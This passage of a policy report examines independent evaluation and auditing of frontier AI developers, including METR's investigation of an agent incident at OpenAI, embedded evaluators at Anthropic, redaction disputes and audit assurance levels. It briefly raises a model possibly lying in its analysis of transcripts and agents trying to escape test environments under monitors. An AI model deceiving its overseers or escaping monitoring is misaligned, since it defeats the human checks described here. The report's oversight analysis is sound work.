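The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to METR, the redactions it did not flag removed nothing important to its conclusions. The training history is still a serious omission, because in Google's accidental experiment one fact about training changed how an evaluator should have read all the model's reasoning.

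METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it checked whether the data were complete by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had left out the agents behind a tenth of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 0.003% chance of including none of those messages (0.9¹⁰⁰). But OpenAI supplied the messages as well as the transcripts, so the check could not catch anything missing from both.

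METR took no fee, following its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits in the six days. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would last a little over seven months. METR used the credits to run copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis. A rival company's model might have been safer to use, but OpenAI would have had to let the transcripts leave its systems.

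METR relies on developers' goodwill, so it needs good working relationships with them. It was also aware that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next accident. It says these concerns affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have had less reason for such concerns.

### Accenture at Anthropic

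An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

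Someone with this access could check much of what outsiders have to take on trust. An embedded evaluator might find a misplaced training penalty by inspecting the reward system's inputs, or learn of an unreleased model from a colleague. But "comparable to an employee's" is vague, since employees of the same company can have very different permissions. Anthropic points out that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

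Anthropic pays for the work directly. It says pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, more than twice UK AISI's budget and 13 times CAISI's. The arrangement should therefore easily pass the test of having enough staff, but it may do so partly by hiring people governments also want.

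Accenture is an odd choice for an independent evaluator because it has so much other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, they would be criticizing a product their colleagues help clients install.

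More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same day. It calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, a condition that Accenture does not appear to meet. It also calls for each company to bring in several organizations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree.

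American accounting law restricts a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

Anthropic has since brought in an evaluator with fewer commercial ties. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with access similar to that of its own employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

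### Who decides what the evaluators publish?

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In private negotiations, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

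The companies fear that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion is to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but might discourage employees from speaking openly. Another is to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, might then have to keep separate teams, and nobody could compare the two companies from the inside.

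Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. If Accenture counts as a new firm, it would have both the closest business ties to Anthropic of any evaluator and the least freedom to criticize it. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

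A company's redactions can remove information that readers need to judge a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this information can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. Readers who are told that something was cut still don't know what it was. It would be fairer to let someone other than the company decide disputed cuts, or to let officials read the full version.

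### Audits by promise and by law

Outside auditing is also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are ready. The government would have had more leverage if it had settled the standards before the signing.

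OpenAI's first steps show how much discretion such promises leave companies. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and said that this met its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that may be true and praises the choice of assessors. But he points out that the agreements fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

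Before the agreements, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. Apollo wants each evaluation to start from a specific safety claim by the developer and to report publicly whether the evidence supports it. Starting from a claim would also help settle what access an evaluator needs. For example, if a company claims that its monitors catch agents trying to leave a test environment, the evaluator needs the monitors' logs and permission to stage escape attempts.

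Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and a developer cannot cancel one because its relationship with the auditor has worsened. But a yearly audit cannot examine every model before its release, since developers release models too often. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about half a year. Yearly audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as security, record-keeping and whether a company follows its own procedures.

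Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with a review after each major release or serious incident and automatic monitoring in between. The Illinois audit requirement may not last long enough for anyone to add the reviews and monitoring, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own audit rules for catastrophic risks.

### How much assurance can an audit give?

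A company can call almost any outside review an audit. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels to show how much confidence a review deserves. At the first level, which they recommend for all frontier developers, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more nonpublic information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole.

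Suppose a company states that its reward system never receives a model's written reasoning. An auditor at the first level might accept a signed statement and check that the model's behavior is consistent with it. An auditor at the second level could read the training settings, inspect a sample of what the reward system received and question the engineers. An auditor at the fourth level, who would have to rule out serious deception, would also need proof that those records were genuine and complete, perhaps from hardware the company could not tamper with.

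The second level would be enough to catch many honest mistakes, such as the training error in Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic had overlooked. At the first level, Anthropic could have signed the statement in good faith and been wrong.

The evidence for an audit could include model internals, training processes, staff interviews, records of how managers made safety decisions, and the company's allocation of computing power. The allocation might reveal an undisclosed model if a large share went to training that no known model accounted for. METR's investigation of OpenAI had some of the depth of a second-level audit, since the team read raw transcripts and spoke at length with nine researchers, but none of the breadth, because it covered one incident over a few weeks.

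Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to keep auditors honest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between companies and auditors would face a waiting period. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a board that Congress created after the Enron scandal oversees accountants. Some of the coauthors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for them, though several of these rules would make auditors' work harder.

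### Would research centers be more independent?

In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggests having federally funded research centers check the NSA's standards, which would avoid any payment by developers. Liu names four candidates, including Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have ties to the agencies that run the testing scheme.

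Liu models the proposal on FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services. Independent assessors examine a service's security, and federal officials decide whether to authorize it. The comparison is slightly imperfect because cloud companies usually hire and pay their FedRAMP assessors, while the research centers would be more independent of industry.

They would do better on staffing than a new agency because they already have technical staff. They would not improve access much, because the NSA's scheme is voluntary. A center could tell the NSA that a benchmark measured the wrong skill, but it would see only what a developer chose to submit and could not make a company hand over its training records.

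A center would also have trouble telling the public what it found, because the benchmarking process is classified and the centers' main customer is the Defense Department. Even a center that is independent of developers can lose its work when a minister wants less testing. One of Liu's candidates is part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose work for the Pentagon's chief tester was caught up in the 2025 cuts.

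Liu's second recommendation is that NIST publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the companies that get new models early. This would cost little and help outsiders more than the first recommendation, since a rejected company could at least see which condition it had failed.

### What would the government still depend on?

The arrangements differ most in who chooses the evaluator and who sees the evidence.

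| | Who chooses and pays | Must the developer give access? | Who controls publication | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI invited METR; no fee, but free computing | No | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | The public report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses and pays | Only under its own agreement | Anthropic, if Accenture counts as a new firm | No legal right to the evidence |
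| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR's usual policy is to take no fee | Only under its own agreement | METR, after some redactions | No legal right to the evidence |
| Research centers | The Defense Department | No | Government agencies | The evidence, as far as developers share it |

The best experiment on choosing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully,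 and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's willingness to deceive, so the choice of auditor probably matters more for AI. A friendly auditor there has more room to interpret results generously and is harder to catch by repeating the measurement. A government could copy the Gujarat system by charging developers a fee and assigning evaluators from an approved list. Developers could fairly object if the list included firms that could not keep secrets. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year.

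Private evaluators do protect the public from one problem, which is that a government may choose not to publish. The White House can quickly replace the head of CAISI, but it has no such power over a nonprofit like METR. After the Trump administration stopped CAISI's reports in June, METR still published its investigation of OpenAI in August and its summary on Opus 5.5 in September. Its president also gave written testimony to the Senate about the Hugging Face break-in.

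Officials who receive only a finished report still cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a weak one. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring verifiers to send their full reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Under METR's terms, the version with more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning went to OpenAI, which decided how much of it everyone else could read. If officials had received it too, they would have needed staff who could understand it.
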